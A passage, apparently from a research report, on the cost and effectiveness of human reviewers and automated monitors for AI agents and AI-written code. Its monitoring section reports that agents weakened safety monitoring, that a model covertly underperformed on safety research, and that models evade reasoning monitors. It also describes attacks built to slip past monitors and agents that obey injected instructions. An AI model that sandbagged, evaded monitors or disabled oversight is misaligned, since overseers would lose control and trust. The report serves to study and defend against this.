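Human involvement cut errors from 27 per hundred to 10 in the bird task but raised them from 27 to 31 in the hotel review task. A check that adds more errors than it removes is not worth having even if it is free. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer who reduces errors today may start to add them once the AI becomes better than they are at the task.

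This should not be applied too directly to review, for two reasons. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is closer to taking advice than to inspecting finished work. The measures also generally give all mistakes equal weight, so a reviewer who wrongly reverses ten harmless decisions but stops one ruinous payment lowers accuracy, yet may still be worth the wage.

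The result has held up with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and summarise experiments with generative AI, then checked samples of the agents' work. Across 171 comparisons, people and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is some reason to give the refund reviewer the part that people do better, perhaps judging a customer's photograph of the damage, rather than ask for a second opinion on the whole refund.

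### Cheaper checks and merely faster ones

If a design change lowers the cost per error caught, it makes the check cheaper without weakening it. Some changes are therefore worth making even though they slow reviewers down, and not all changes that speed reviewers up are worthwhile.

Specific instructions can slow reviewers down but still reduce the time they spend per error caught. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) hired 307 people online to label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not accessible to wheelchair users. Some received a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Others received specific rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most two centimetres, and a handrail on any ramp. The rules raised accuracy from 74.9% to 85.6% and the time per image from 2.56 to 2.95 seconds, or 15%.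 On the inaccessible entrances, the equivalent of errors here, accuracy rose from 60% to 76%, so the time spent per inaccessible entrance found fell by about 9%.

The researchers used the same rules to decide which labels were correct, so people who had the rules also had the marking scheme. This weakens the result more as evidence about accessibility than as evidence about review, because a retailer's written policy defines a correct refund. Incomplete rules raised accuracy only to 76.8%, so most of the benefit came from the details. Better rules might also help with the kind of error Beck and colleagues' participants caught only 31% of the time.

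Paying for accuracy had less effect. Laux and colleagues offered half of the participants £3 on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were right. Those participants took 27% longer and got 80.1% of labels right, compared with 78.2% for the others. Someone with 80% accuracy would earn the bonus about two times in three, so the bonuses cost roughly £1 per extra correct label, compared with base pay of 4.5 pence per label. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants and found no meaningful effect, perhaps because few people expected to win it. Neither study tested a bonus tied to planted errors, which is the kind that performs best in the economic models.

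Reviewers can catch fewer errors when they also have to correct them. When Beck and colleagues required people to enter the correct value for every figure they rejected, people rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. A deployer that combines checking and correction in one job avoids a handover but gives reviewers a reason to let errors through.

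Summaries of an agent's work are harder to judge. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three designs on finished tasks:

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Time per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 294 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

The comparison is rough because the designs used different tasks and participants were thinking aloud. Reviewers spent the least time per error found with the linked text, at 563 seconds, compared with 831 for the list and 1,092 for the flowchart. A deployer for whom errors are expensive might still prefer the list, because reviewers missed fewer errors with it. They missed more with the flowchart than with the linked text. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable,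 and a flowchart shows the process but not how well the agent carried out each step.

The redesigned display in the controlled study combined the list with links into the agent's full record. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds with this display, down from 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms. When participants missed an error, their average confidence in the answer was higher with the redesigned display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A reviewer who is surer of a wrong answer may be less likely to ask a colleague about it.

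Confidence signals also save money by reducing the number of items that people check. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that showing people the AI's confidence had no significant effect on the joint performance of people and AI. Using the same signal to decide which items people see could still save a lot of money. In Ahuja's tests of this approach, citations and stated confidence roughly halved the share of output that needed review.

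The signal behind this saving was weak. Given one right and one wrong output picked at random, a useless signal would rank the right one higher 50% of the time. The tool's stated confidence did so 63% of the time, and a version that also re-read its own work did so 65% of the time. For summaries of real fund documents, confidence was almost useless, at 52%.

Self-verification reduced the share of output reviewed only slightly further, to 44%. In hindsight, reviewers would have had to check 47% of that version's output on average to stay within the 1% error limit, so the rule for choosing what to check let too much through. Ahuja describes it as the only version that broke the limit, but it did so in just one more configuration than the version with citations and confidence alone, which is weak evidence that self-verification is riskier. The stronger objection is that it took almost twice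 as long to run and was no more accurate.

Ahuja calculated these review shares without any human reviewers and did not account for the errors that reviewers would miss. The tool with citations and confidence got 5.2% of its outputs wrong. If errors equal to 1% of all outputs stay in the unreviewed half, the reviewed half contains the other 4.2%. Reviewers with a 54% detection rate would miss almost half of those, leaving 2.9% of all outputs wrong, nearly three times the 1% limit. Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that reviewers settle nine in ten escalated cases looks similarly optimistic. A confidence signal does make checking cheaper, but the saving depends on the reviewers' detection rate, which has to be measured.

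### Longer sessions and longer work

Laux and colleagues' participants finished in under five minutes, and Beck and colleagues' participants checked ten figures each, whereas the refund reviewer checks 160 refunds a day. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so the rates from short experiments probably overstate the share of errors a reviewer catches in the afternoon. People who know their only job is to judge an answer are also likely to be more alert than people who want to get on with their own work. The low stakes in experiments have the opposite effect, since employees may care more about an error than someone hired for a few minutes.

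The web agent's answers took people between four and nine minutes to check. That may be typical of many systems in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites the survey of 86 deployed agents as finding that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. But agents can now work for hours, and these experiments did not test how well people review the output of such long runs. The GDPval experts' assessments include a review time for larger tasks but not the share of errors the experts caught.

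Longer work is likely to be harder to check for reasons beyond its length. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted to do other things while the agent ran, and several found its record repetitive and tiring to read when they came back. In the controlled study, every participant complained at least once that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough. A record of the agent's steps does little to help a reviewer judge how thorough the search was, because it lists the sources the agent opened but not the better ones it never looked for.

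## Measured costs and limits of automated monitoring

An automated monitor can review hours of an agent's work, usually for a small fraction of a human reviewer's pay. AI developers and university researchers have measured what such monitors cost and how much they catch. Their results suggest that a cheap monitor can make human review affordable again for a deployer like the refund retailer, because people then check only what it flags. Whether it does depends far more on how many false alarms the monitor raises than on the price of running it.

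### Where the cost comes from

A monitor built on a language model costs money for every token it reads and every token it writes. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the cost of monitoring one run of an agent as

cost = k_in × R + k_out × N × W.

R is the total number of tokens the monitor reads across all checks in a run, and W is the total it writes if it gives one verdict per check. N is the number of verdicts per check, which can be more than one because averaging several gives a steadier score. The prices per input and output token, k_in and k_out, depend on the monitoring model.

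The number of checks greatly affects the cost of monitoring if the monitor rereads the whole record each time. Suppose a run has 20 messages of 500 tokens each. Reading each message once takes 10,000 tokens, while rereading everything so far after each message takes 105,000. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading once costs 0.1 cents and rereading costs about 1 cent. With 40 messages, these costs rise to 0.2 cents and 4.1 cents. Providers can reduce this growth by caching text that the model has already processed.

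Having a monitor read the whole history, rather than only the agent's current message, can be worth the money. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial transcripts. In some, a user pursued a harmful goal over several requests, and in others the agent obeyed a malicious instruction in something it had read, such as an email. With each monitor allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, one that saw the whole history caught 94% of the harmful user goals and 99.7% of the obeyed instructions, compared with 78% and 82% for one that saw only the current message.

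Having the monitor reason at length before its verdict was much less cost-effective. With one model, the monitor wrote 49 to 80 times as many tokens and became slightly better at ranking harmful transcripts above harmless ones. With another, it wrote 38 to 113 times as many tokens and became slightly worse at this ranking.

A more expensive model may not help either. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that sometimes "went rogue" by taking harmful actions outside their task. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, monitoring cost $0.30 per 1,000 agent steps and caught 95% of rogue runs. With Claude Opus 4, it cost $15, fifty times as much, and caught 93%. Both flagged 5.6% of clean runs. The test had only 108 rogue runs, too few to tell the two detection rates apart.

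When a monitor checks frequently, false alarms also accumulate over a run, just as errors accumulate over a long chain of automated steps.

### Cascades and probes

A cascade saves money by running the expensive monitor on only part of the traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate its cost per case as

c₁ + f × c₂,

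where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one and f is the escalation rate. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, f is in practice the share of harmless cases that the cheap check passes on.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic in which a cheap classifier checks all traffic and escalates about 10% of it to an expensive one. The cheap classifier costs about a third as much as the expensive one. If the expensive classifier costs 1 per case, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that, so escalating less would save little, and a large further saving requires a cheaper first check.

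A probe is a small classifier that scores the internal activations a model produces as it processes text, so no second model has to process the same text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model. If a probe that needs almost no compute replaces the cascade's first-stage classifier and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the cascade's compute falls from 43% to about 5.5% of what running the second-stage classifier on all traffic would take. This is roughly the eightfold reduction the researchers report.

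In a 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways to monitor a model by reusing its computation, testing them on requests for help with biological weapons. A probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. Retraining only the model's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the computation. Using either method as the first stage of a cascade cut the strongest classifier's computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. The exact saving is uncertain because the researchers used illustrative figures for both methods' computation, as Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. They also didn't test the methods against attacks designed to defeat them.

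Google DeepMind found something similar when it looked for requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes cost over 10,000 times less than a language-model monitor. Their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for a monitor using Gemini 2.5 Flash. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Passing about 8% of cases from the probe to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

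The selected probe did much worse on some kinds of input than it did on average. It missed 26% of attacks spread over a conversation, while Flash missed 14%. It also missed 42% of requests that another model had rewritten to look innocent, while Flash missed 21%. Probes have particular trouble with long inputs. A simple probe that Kramár and colleagues had trained on short texts missed 99% of harmful requests inside very long ones. Their selected design missed only 3%, but a deployer that bought a probe because it did well on short texts could get almost no protection on an agent's long transcripts.

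Probes also require access to the model's activations. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips. A retailer that buys model use by the token normally doesn't, so it has to either rely on the provider's probes, which are trained to detect what concerns the provider, or build its cascade from separate models.

A probe can even reduce the total cost of running an agent. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict within the first few rounds whether an agent would fail at its task, and stopped the runs predicted to fail. With a target of keeping 90% of the runs that would have succeeded, this saved between 25% and 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and the task. The agents were small models playing a crafting game or shopping in a simulated store, and the probes predicted failure rather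 than harm. Stopping runs early is also only worthwhile if losing or repeating up to a tenth of the successful runs costs less than the tokens saved.

### Anthropic's classifiers, from 23.7% to about 1%

The best-documented fall in monitoring costs comes from Anthropic's classifiers against misuse, which mainly target requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic, it blocked 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own safety training. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

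Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then compared four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that drew detailed enough answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Extra computation (earlier design = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
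| One classifier that reads both sides together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The percentages people quote from this work have different baselines. The 23.7% is a share of the cost of running the guarded model. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the earlier design's extra cost, so it equals about 0.8% of the cost of running the model (3.5% of 23.7%). This fits Anthropic's statement that the new system adds about 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage on a cheaper model, about 5% if it cost a fifth as much to run and escalated the same share of traffic.

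The new system refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when the researchers reran the earlier design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073%, a baseline that makes the drop about a third. The two designs in the middle of the table both refused queries slightly less often than the final one.

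The cascade of two classifiers cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier that reads both sides, but using a newer model for the expensive stage cut the cost threefold by itself. Some of the saving therefore came from the general fall in the price of a given capability rather than from better monitoring design.

The evidence that costs fell is stronger than the evidence that protection improved. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If it had been as weak as the earlier design, they would have expected to find about four, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. But the results give no sign that the cheaper system is weaker than the earlier one.

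### When a cheaper cascade catches less

StepShield's cascade, by contrast, cut the price from $0.30 to $0.077 per 1,000 steps. Its first stage, a set of 847 text patterns associated with security problems, cost essentially nothing to run. It settled 74% of steps and passed the other 26% to the GPT-4.1-mini judge.

| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 steps | Rogue runs caught | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
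| AI judge on every step | $0.30 | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Patterns, then AI judge | $0.077 | 75.9% | 44.4% |

StepShield's design probably differs from Anthropic's mainly in what the first stage can decide. Anthropic's probe can only clear a case or send it for closer review, while StepShield's patterns could also declare a step rogue without further review, and they flagged a lot of ordinary code. Felicia and colleagues found that the patterns often fired well before the agent did anything wrong. Only 23% of the patterns' detections came within the three steps after the agent first went rogue, about what random timing would produce, compared with 89% of the AI judge's.

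These false-alarm rates may not carry over to other work. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the AI judge flagged 36.4% of clean runs and the cascade flagged 25.8%, reversing their order from the smaller set. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because the clean runs in the larger one came from the same templates they used to develop the patterns. That is a good reason, but the judge's false-alarm rate still changed sixfold between the two sets, which suggests that deployers have to measure false alarms on their own traffic rather than rely on a benchmark.

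Pramod and colleagues found another source of false alarms. They changed the endings of harmful transcripts so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the edited transcripts, compared with 10% of ordinary harmless traffic. The people who clear alerts could therefore stay just as busy even if an agent gets better at refusing.

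### The refund agent with a monitor

At a 1% error rate, reviewing every refund costs the retailer $1.80 per refund and saves $1.05. Suppose the retailer adds a monitor that costs $0.01 per refund, catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of all refunds. A reviewer then spends the usual three minutes on each flagged refund and nobody looks at the rest. The cost per refund is

$0.01 + 0.05 × $1.80 = $0.10.

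If the reviewer recognises 70% of the flagged errors, the saving is

0.01 × 0.80 × 0.70 × $150 = $0.84.

The retailer gains $0.74 per refund when people review only the refunds the monitor flags, whereas reviewing everything would lose it $0.75. Human review therefore remains affordable as a second stage, even though it is too expensive as a first. Out of 10,000 refunds, the monitor flags 500, of which 80 are wrong. The reviewer's queue therefore has a 16% error rate instead of 1%, which should make errors easier to notice and make it cheaper to motivate reviewers to stay attentive.

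The arrangement also does better than full review when the $300 of outside loss per error is included. It saves $2.52 at a cost of $0.10, while full review saves $3.15 at a cost of $1.80. Reviewing the unflagged refunds would still not be worthwhile, because only about 0.2% of them are wrong. Each review would prevent an average of $0.66 in losses, less than the $1.80 it costs.

Nine of the ten cents pay for people, so a monitor that flags more refunds without catching more errors quickly becomes expensive. The table keeps the detection rate at 80% and uses the retailer's volume of 1,600 refunds a day.

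| Refunds flagged | Flagged refunds that are wrong | Cost per refund | Saving per refund | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | $0.10 | $0.84 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 4% | $0.37 | $0.84 | 2 |
| 46% | 1.7% | $0.84 | $0.84 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 1.3% | $1.09 | $0.84 | 6 |

The arrangement breaks even when the monitor flags about 46% of refunds, but the retailer should keep the rate well below that. Each extra flag costs $1.80 and is worthwhile only if the refund has at least a 1.7% chance of being wrong. A retailer that can adjust the monitor's threshold should lower it until the least suspicious flagged refund has about that chance.

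A less attentive reviewer leaves much less room for false alarms. At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the saving falls to $0.16 per refund, and the arrangement loses money once the monitor flags more than about 8.5% of refunds. False alarms may themselves make the reviewer less attentive, because real errors become a smaller share of the queue.

StepShield's figures show that a cascade with lower computing costs can cost more overall because it raises more false alarms. Runs in StepShield averaged about 13 steps, so the cascade saved about 0.3 cents of computation per run compared with the AI judge. If human review cost $1.80 per flag, the extra false alarms would add about 70 cents per clean run. With the cascade's detection and false-alarm rates, the refund retailer would spend slightly more on monitoring and review than it saved, but with the AI judge's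 rates it would gain about 87 cents per refund.

The retailer could also drop the reviewer and let the monitor block refunds directly. This would stop every error the monitor catches, including the 30% that the reviewer would have let through, but it would also refuse 420 valid refunds in every 10,000. By this arithmetic, the reviewer is worth keeping if wrongly refusing a customer costs the retailer more than about $11. The customer bears some of the cost of a wrong refusal, so a retailer may remove the reviewer even when keeping one would be better overall.

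### Blind spots that monitors share

A second monitor saves money only if it catches enough of the errors the first one missed to cover its own cost and the cost of its extra false alarms. Suppose it also costs a cent, catches 80% of errors and raises as many false alarms as the first. If the two make mistakes independently, the second catches 16 of the 20 errors per 10,000 refunds that the first missed, and the retailer gains about 8 cents per refund. If it catches only 5 of those 20, and most of its false alarms are still on refunds the first didn't flag, the retailer loses about 3 cents per refund.

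Catalini and colleagues assumed that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check. The measurements here mostly concern the narrower question of whether monitors share blind spots with each other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that two separate classifiers ranked attempted attacks more similarly than a probe and a classifier did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it cost less. Adding a monitor that works from different information may therefore be better value than adding another of the same kind.

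A second monitor from a different company may still miss the same attacks as the first. Pramod and colleagues gave nine models from five developers the same instructions, which asked them to judge the intent of the tasks in a transcript. All nine did poorly on malicious instructions in outside material. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, they ranked the harmful one higher 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers asked the same models to judge the agent's actions instead, the range rose to between 81% and 99%. In this case the problem was the instructions rather than the models, and fixing it cost almost nothing.

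The benchmark makes this failure look somewhat worse than it is. Its harmless transcripts also contained malicious instructions, but the agent ignored them. A monitor that flags such a transcript has correctly detected an attempted attack, which a deployer might want to know about. A single model wrote all of the agents' messages and tool results in the benchmark, so real transcripts could be harder or easier to judge.

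Running one monitor repeatedly doesn't remove its blind spots. Pramod and colleagues cite SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to get past monitors. A monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials. They also cite research in which three diverse monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same monitor.

A deployer may not learn about a blind spot for a long time. If the refund retailer reviews a random 1% of unflagged refunds, it checks about 15 a day. If 0.2% of those refunds are wrong and the reviewer notices 70% of errors, the retailer will find one missed error about every six weeks, which is too few to show whether the monitor catches 80% of errors or 70%.

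### People for the alerts and space for the logs

The refund retailer needs only half a reviewer because its errors are fairly common. When harms are rare, reviewers do much more work for each real case they find. At StepShield's rogue rate of 8.1%, about 60% of the AI judge's alerts are correct. If one run in a hundred were rogue, 15% of alerts would be correct, and if one in 10,000 were, reviewers would clear nearly 600 alerts for each real case. A monitor for very rare harms therefore needs a false-alarm rate closer to the 0.05% of Anthropic's classifiers than to StepShield's 5.6%.

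Srikumar and Nguyen expect the monitoring of AI agents to run into the same problem with alerts as cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands a day and routinely miss important ones. They cite a figure that 71% of security-centre staff experience burnout. They also note that clearing an alert can require expertise. When a monitor flags an agent's decision about a bank's new client, someone has to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. At the professional rate of $3.65 for three minutes, the retailer's ten cents per refund would rise to about 19 cents, and a difficult case would take much longer than three minutes.

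The cost of storing logs is harder to estimate, and Srikumar and Nguyen give no price. Storing the refund agent's logs as plain text should cost little. A run of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, so 1,600 runs a day produce about 23 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Larger costs are more likely to come from searching and protecting the logs, and from agents whose runs are hundreds of times longer.

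The activations that a probe reads take much more space to store than the text. If a model produces 4,096 numbers per token at one layer and each takes two bytes, the activations need about 2,000 times as much space. The refund agent would generate nearly 50 terabytes of them a year. A deployer that wants to train a better probe later would probably save the text and run the model over it again, which moves the cost from storage to computation. That can still be expensive for long inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, largely because the activations didn't fit in the chips' memory.

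Srikumar and Nguyen suggest logging only a sample of agents' activity, as some network security systems do when they record one packet in a thousand. Sampling works for measuring how often something happens, but it is much less useful for investigating a particular wrong payment, because the log probably won't include it. Records of an agent's work can also be split among several companies that don't share them, so the deployer can't assemble the full history however much it spends. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend a common format for agents' records, with privacy protections built in from the start.

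### Monitors that missed the problem or lost their power

The measurements so far come from tests in which researchers knew what the monitor should find. OpenAI has described several cases from its own work in which its researchers did not. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

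OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors mostly missed this. Poor work is hard for a monitor to flag because the record may contain no forbidden action. Detecting it requires an estimate of how good the work should have been. For difficult tasks, making that estimate could cost nearly as much as redoing the work, which would remove most of the price advantage of automated monitoring.

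ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade monitors of their written reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly when it had told them to try. It found Astra less likely overall than an earlier model to violate security and safety restrictions.

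An agent that weakens its monitor lowers the detection rate but barely changes the cost of monitoring. A deployer can guard against this by keeping the monitor's settings where the agent can't change them and by running cases with known errors through the monitor every day. These tests are cheaper for monitors than for people because a monitor that keeps no memory between cases can't learn to recognise the test cases, so they can be reused. The retailer could rerun the same 84 sentinel refunds for 84 cents a day, provided it removed them before they reached a reviewer. A sudden drop in the number caught would show within a day that the monitor had stopped working, but the test can't find kinds of error that nobody thought to include.

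## Records from deployed systems: software, content moderation and robotaxis

Software companies, social media platforms and robotaxi operators have people checking machines on a larger scale than any experiment. Their records rarely show how many errors a check missed, but they do show which checks a company kept once machines did most of the work. In all three fields, people now check a smaller share of what the machines do. One well-documented software company gave each reviewer more work and had AI review the rest. Platforms cut moderators, and robotaxi operators removed the person from the car but kept a small remote staff.

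### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that makes customer-support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

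The company also had more developers by then, so total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold. The table scales the published shares to every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
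| Reviewed by nobody except, perhaps, an AI | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person looked at rose ninefold. The company skipped some reviews, automated others and made some human reviews less thorough at the same time.

The thinning of review is clearest in the figures for individual reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful reviewers should have had more to comment on, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, though, since a small, correct change needs none.

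The records show how long pull requests waited, but not how long reviewers spent reading them. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision and received about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered further because fewer pull requests got such comments. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

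Cost alone doesn't explain why the company let human review decline. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about $19 per pull request, enough to pay for 16 minutes of a colleague's time at the American professional rate of $73 an hour. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing all 44 of a developer's monthly pull requests would have cost about $810, slightly less than the company was already paying for tokens. But it would also have taken 11 hours a month, up from about five, from engineers whose employer was counting their merged pull requests.

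### What the revert rate can and cannot tell

A revert undoes an earlier change, so it is a rough sign that an error got through. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, but their number rose. By April 2026, He and colleagues estimate, AI use was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer and 1.8 times as many pull requests. This fits the prediction of Naito's volume argument that the failure rate falls while the total number of failures rises.

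Bug fixes grew faster, to 2.6 times their earlier number. That could mean that AI code had more bugs or that developers had time to fix old ones. To find out, He and colleagues looked at the week after each merge. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after an AI-labelled change than after another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The difference between these two increases is too small to distinguish from chance, so developers seem to have been more active in general rather than specifically repairing AI code.

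He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it supports little more than that. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and may prefer to patch the fault instead. Security holes and hard-to-maintain designs can go unnoticed for years, and fewer people were now reading the code.

A stable revert rate also can't show that thinner review was harmless. The share of changes with uncaught errors depends on both the error rate and the detection rate. If 4% of AI-written changes contain errors and review catches 60% of them, 1.6% of changes have uncaught errors. If the error rate falls to 2% and the detection rate falls to 20%, the share is still 1.6%. The models improved several times during the study, so something like this may well have happened. In that case, the company saved money on review but gave up the reduction in errors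 that better models would have brought.

The setting also favoured AI. The company did not limit token spending, and many of its repositories were new. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in new repositories, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in those from before 2022.

### Whether other software companies did the same

Public code shows a similar decline in review, though rates differ between contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed AI-made pull requests less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a minority of very prolific people account for it. The study classes some contributors as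 "fleet operators", presumably people who run many coding agents at once. Colleagues reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% later.

Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Mislabelling may explain part of this pattern, since only 17% of pull requests had detectable traces of AI by the end of the study, and code pasted from a chatbot may leave none. But the company that He and colleagues studied had its own labels, and there too an AI-written change was no less likely to get a human review than the same author's other changes that month. Review seems to have thinned because of the amount of work reaching reviewers, regardless of whether a person or AI wrote it.

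People at Google still review every code change, at least formally. By April 2026 AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. According to a Russian account of the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), developers handed 11.9% of pull requests entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. About 88% still needed a person's edits, and a person checked every change before release.

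The 88% is what remains after subtracting the wholly delegated share. It is not an error rate, because a developer may edit a change to improve it or to alter its purpose. In the O-ring models' terms, it mostly counts people who still perform a step in the work. As delegation grows, that step disappears, leaving only a final check by someone who didn't help write the code and may understand it less well. The figures also don't show how long each check takes. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. If people spent the same total hours reading it, each line would get an eighth as much time.

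### Where the extra code stops

The broadest evidence suggests that review is one of a series of obstacles between writing code and releasing it. If it were the only one, code would pile up before review and move freely afterwards. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with data on their use of AI tools. The table gives the estimated effect of the tools at each stage.

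| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20% or 30% |

The figures for lines of code and pull requests come from LeadDev's account of the study, and the figure for projects comes from MIT Sloan's. MIT Sloan puts the rise in releases at 30%, while Quartz (2026) and LeadDev put it at 20%. By either figure, most of the extra code is never released to users.

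Lines of code grew much faster than pull requests, which implies that the average pull request contained about five times as many lines as before. Reviewers reading at a constant speed would need more than eight times as many hours to keep up. Nobody in these records hired on that scale, so reviewers must have read faster, skipped more or left work waiting.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, lower than the 0.5 in the earlier example of drafting and checking documents. With equal weights on the two, an assumption made here for simplicity, this gives

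output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both start at 1. Raising A by 180% raises output by 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. If people then put in 10% more effort, output would be 36% above its starting level. An extra hour of human work is therefore worth a great deal in this equation.

That human work includes testing, fitting changes together and deciding what to build, as well as review. The paper also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use. Extra reviewers would not increase use, because the limit there is demand for more apps.

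The company that doubled its output did treat review as the obstacle. It merged twice as many changes per developer partly because it no longer required a person to look at each one. A firm's release figure may stay low because the firm is still checking changes properly, and a sharp rise may mean that it has stopped.

### Reports of security flaws that outran the fixes

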